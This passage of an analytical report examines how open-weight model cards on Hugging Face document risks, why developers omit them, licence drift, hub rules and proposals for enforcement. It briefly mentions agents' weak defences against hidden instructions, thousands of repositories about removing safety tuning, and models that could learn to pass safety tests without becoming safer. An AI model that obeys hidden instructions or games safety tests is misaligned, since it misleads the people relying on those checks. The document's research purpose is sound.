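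The share of model cards with a risk section fell from 17% in October 2022 to 14% in 2024, while the share with real content in that section fell from 13% (4,179 cards) to 2%. The number of cards with real content more than doubled, but the total number of cards grew 14-fold. Very few of the 2022 sections were empty, so the template that includes a risk section seems to have spread after that. Asking contributors to describe risks mostly produced empty sections.

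The 2,672 original texts also took little work to write. If each had taken a full working day, they would total about 21,000 hours, or roughly ten people working for a year. This estimate excludes any testing behind the texts, which could have taken much longer.

Most of the risks contributors describe concern bias and offensive output (44%) or a model's failures and limitations (37%). An entry in the second group might warn that a model can't handle texts longer than 128 tokens, which is closer to a bug report than to safety research. Only 4% of the risks concern malicious use, compared with 22% of the harms in a public database of AI incidents. The database relies on news reports, so it probably overstates how common dramatic misuse is, but the difference is large. Fewer than 1% of the risks concern AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

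### Why estimates range from 2% to 75%

Other studies report much higher shares. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automated tool to extract information about 97,940 models and found a safety-risk assessment for 9.76% of them. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found safety-related terms for 75.2% of the 500 most downloaded models.

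Two smaller studies help explain the gap. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 cards and found that about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, searched the cards of 1,869 popular models for words related to ethics. They found 656 matches, checked 243 by hand and rejected 36% of those. If the unchecked matches were similar, about 22% of the cards discussed ethics.

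| Source | Models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | All with a card, 2024 | Real content about risks | 2.1% |
| Erfan and colleagues | Over 100 downloads, 2026 | A risk assessment that the tool could extract | 9.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | Among the 2,000 most downloaded, 2023 | Text about ethics | about 22% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | A varied sample of 100, 2025 | Any mention of safety evaluation | about 65% |
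| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded, 2026 | At least one safety term | 75.2% |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of models. Companies with staff to write documentation publish many of the most popular models, while most models on the hub have few users.

The tests also differ in strictness. Chae and colleagues required only a single matching word. Many of the false matches that Gao and colleagues rejected came from words such as "private", which also appears in phrases like "private dataset". Chae and colleagues found terms connected with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256 of the 500 models, and it seems unlikely that all of these were warnings about weapons. The 75.2% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of cards that discuss risks seriously.

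The 9.76% figure is probably too low. The tool that Erfan and colleagues used found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, but Mamirov and colleagues found that roughly 60% of the cards they studied discussed uses a model was not meant for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear.

The 2.1% figure is the most useful for judging how many contributors write about risks. The figure for the top 500 better describes what a typical user sees, because downloads are so concentrated.

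Among those 500 models, a model's popularity doesn't predict how much safety content its card contains. The publisher matters much more. Meta and Google use many safety terms in their cards, while Alibaba's Qwen team uses few. Erfan and colleagues also found that 28.6% of models with a stated licence, a named dataset and a linked paper had a risk assessment, compared with 1.3% of models with none of these. Documentation seems to depend on the habits of a company or research group, and these habits haven't spread to most people who adapt its models.

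Software also shapes what people publish. The phrase "automatically generated" appears in the model cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges and quantizations, so Laufer and colleagues suggest it comes from the programs people use for training. A program that fills in a card could also run a short safety test and add the result, so even contributors who never read a guideline would report safety results.

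### Why developers leave risks out

In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who publish generative models, 14 of whom fine-tune models. Several doubted that anyone read the risk section. One had documented ethical issues at length and never received a comment on them. Another, who makes models for creative writing, said users preferred to ask questions on Discord.

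Many developers also didn't know how to measure the risks. One said he would report whatever was easiest to quantify, and considered bias and offensive language "way too hard" because they vary between cultures. Another tested his model for bias in handling faces because the test was easy to run and others had used it. He didn't report how often the model invented facts because he rarely saw companies do so. Developers therefore copy each other's choice of tests as well as their text, and a risk without a popular benchmark may go unmentioned.

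Others held back out of self-interest. One asked why anyone would "want to share their weaknesses". A developer at a start-up said the company was focusing on efficiency, which it could advertise, and might look at false statements later. Some withheld details of their training data because it included copyrighted material.

Developers also disagreed about whose job it was to document risks. One saw no need to report bias from a public dataset, reasoning that people already knew about it and someone else might be checking. The creative-writing developer worried that describing proper uses could make him liable for improper ones. "The documentation doesn't prevent any risk," he said, because he had no control over who abused the model. Another developer pasted the same disclaimer into every model card.

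The interviewees had agreed to discuss documentation, so they probably cared about it more than most contributors do. A tool could help people who don't know what to test, but it would do little for those who think the section is pointless or bad for business.

Norms led to safety work in some teams. One developer's organisation had an ethics team that tried to make the model produce offensive content before release, then helped write the risk section. Another group recorded environmental effects because one member took on the task. EleutherAI had its own release customs, including a refusal to publish a model of unprecedented size. In each case, a particular person or group was responsible for the work. Nobody seems to have counted how many hobbyists test for harmful behaviour before they publish.

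### A tool that suggests risks

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool to help developers who struggle to think of risks. The tool uses a model's description to find similar models that have risk sections, along with reports of real incidents. A language model then turns this material into a list of risks for the new model, links each risk to a possible use and suggests ways to reduce it. Risks that affect more uses or have already caused harm come first in the list.

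The researchers first tested the tool on popular models that already had good risk sections. When it drew on ten similar models, it recovered 75% of the risks developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. The other 80% may still have been valid, because even good risk sections leave things out. The researchers read the suggestions for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of the suggestions relevant.

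They then asked 50 developers to write to a manager for approval to use a chatbot in hiring. Each developer used both an ordinary card and one of the tool's reports, and 74% preferred the report. In a second trial, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for a media industry task. The reports led them to choose more cautiously and explain their choices better.

Participants in both trials read about risks in order to choose a model. Neither trial measured whether developers with the tool would publish better cards or run more tests. The tool draws its suggestions from existing cards and incidents, so it can remind developers to check for known problems but can't discover new ones. If developers just pasted in its output, cards would have fuller risk sections without any more safety research.

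### Licences that loosen as people copy models

Some companies use licences to forbid harmful uses. Google's Gemma licence does this and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the terms. But contributors often replace it with Apache 2.0 or MIT, common open-source licences without these restrictions.

Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84% of licence changes between parent and derivative models moved from an earlier licence to a later one. Commercial and restrictive licences dominate the start of the order, and none of the last eight is commercial. Some changes may be mistakes or software defaults rather than deliberate attempts to avoid the rules, and a new label doesn't necessarily cancel the original terms. But someone who downloads the derivative may never learn about those terms.

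Many popular models have few restrictions on use. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the top 500 models used permissive licences and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it. A court may not enforce terms that users had no reasonable chance to see. The Apache licence also grants such broad rights that it leaves little room for a separate list of forbidden uses.

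Even with a valid policy, a developer usually can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Chae and colleagues propose standard safety cards, standard use policies and licences written for open-weight models, so that each supports the others. *Stronger Together* (2023) examined how ethical charters, legal tools and technical documentation fit together. Clearer terms could make it easier to act against a company that misuses a model, but would probably help little against an anonymous hobbyist. They also wouldn't produce much safety research unless they required someone to test the model.

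### Hub rules and the limits of control

Hubs can remove a model, which licences can't do. Civitai made models of real people harder to find by removing them, although some of the sharing moved to 4chan. Hugging Face still hosted more than 12,000 repositories related to safety removal in early 2026, so its rules either allow most of them or don't keep them out.

Removing a harmful model can protect people, but moderators presumably do most of that work. A ban encourages contributors to avoid certain models but gives them little reason to study the ones they publish.

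Some open-source developers reject the idea that they should control how people use their work. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) is a study of a community that makes deepfake software. Members of the community believed they couldn't control its use, since anyone could download the code and open-source principles allow people to use it for any purpose. Many also saw the technology as neutral, or thought someone else would build it anyway.

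The researchers distinguished harm caused by faults in software from harm caused by its use. Public code lets outsiders find and fix faults, but it does much less to stop someone who wants to make a sexual deepfake, because the software is doing what that person wants. This could help explain why model cards contain much more about failures than about malicious use. Developers can fix a failure, which also improves the model.

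The deepfake community's argument is strongest for finished software that people run at home. Contributors have more control before they publish, when they can decide which features to build, what data to use and whether to release a model.

### The case that openness itself supports safety

The Columbia Convening, a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024, took a more hopeful view. An earlier open letter, which the two organisations coordinated and more than 1,800 people signed, had called openness "an antidote not a poison". François and colleagues set out several reasons to expect openness to make AI safer:

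- Outsiders can inspect open models more closely. With access to a model's raw probabilities, for example, they can calculate measures of a safety filter's accuracy that some closed services make impossible.
- Developers who run their own models and filters don't have to worry that a company will change them without notice.
- Communities can adapt safeguards to their own languages and needs instead of accepting one company's idea of harm.
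- Cybersecurity experts generally think that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway.

The first argument is well supported, since much academic interpretability research needs open weights. The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker because a company can fix its software after a public tool reveals a flaw, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. All four arguments also concern what openness makes possible, and the model-card data show that most contributors don't use the opportunity, at least when they document their models.

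François and colleagues said the community lacked important tools. There were too few safety tests for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound. AI agents had weak defences against hidden instructions and against attacks that combine several harmless-looking steps. The people most affected by AI had few ways to influence how others tested it. Makers of open image datasets struggled to get the tools and expertise to filter out child sexual abuse material. Existing safety tools often duplicated each other or didn't work together. These problems matter more for open models because most closed services have some built-in filters.

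Progress since then has been uneven. Gray Swan's contests have produced thousands of tests for hidden instructions, though most aren't public. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have released better interpretability tools, and EleutherAI has studied how to remove dangerous material from training data. Yet in 2026 Casper and colleagues still found little research on safeguards designed for open-weight models. The organisers say their work informed the French government's AI summit in February 2025, but there is no good evidence on how much of the later work it caused. No one appears to have checked which gaps on the list remain.

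### Would enforcement help?

Mamirov and colleagues argue that voluntary guidelines give developers too little reason to change. Good documentation takes time and can reveal weaknesses to competitors, while users and regulators have no easy way to compare model cards. The 100 cards they examined, along with documents from five leading companies, used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. More than 90% of the cards described a model's design and test scores, so contributors can document a model when they see a reason to.

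François and colleagues partly agree. They write that developers need incentives and constraints, and that where regulation is unsettled, the main motive is often fear of a damaged reputation. That motive is much weaker for a hobbyist with an anonymous account. Public rankings can motivate hobbyists, but the best-known ones have rewarded capability.

The law doesn't require most contributors to do safety work either. Chae and colleagues note that the safety disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and those in a Californian law to models trained with more than 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb is that fine-tuning takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations, less than a two-millionth of the European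 threshold.

A hub could set its own requirements at little cost. Mamirov and colleagues built a system in which three language models search for a model's documentation and vote on how complete it is. Checking 50 models cost less than $3. At that price, Hugging Face could check the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads for under $6,000. These models make up only 3.3% of the hub, so most contributors would face no extra work.

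Enforcement would probably fill many blank sections, but not necessarily with anything useful. A contributor could have a language model write a convincing list of risks in seconds, and a system that checks only whether the text is complete might approve it. Hugging Face could instead require a result from a safety test it runs itself. This result would be harder to fake, although contributors could still learn to pass the test without making their models safer.
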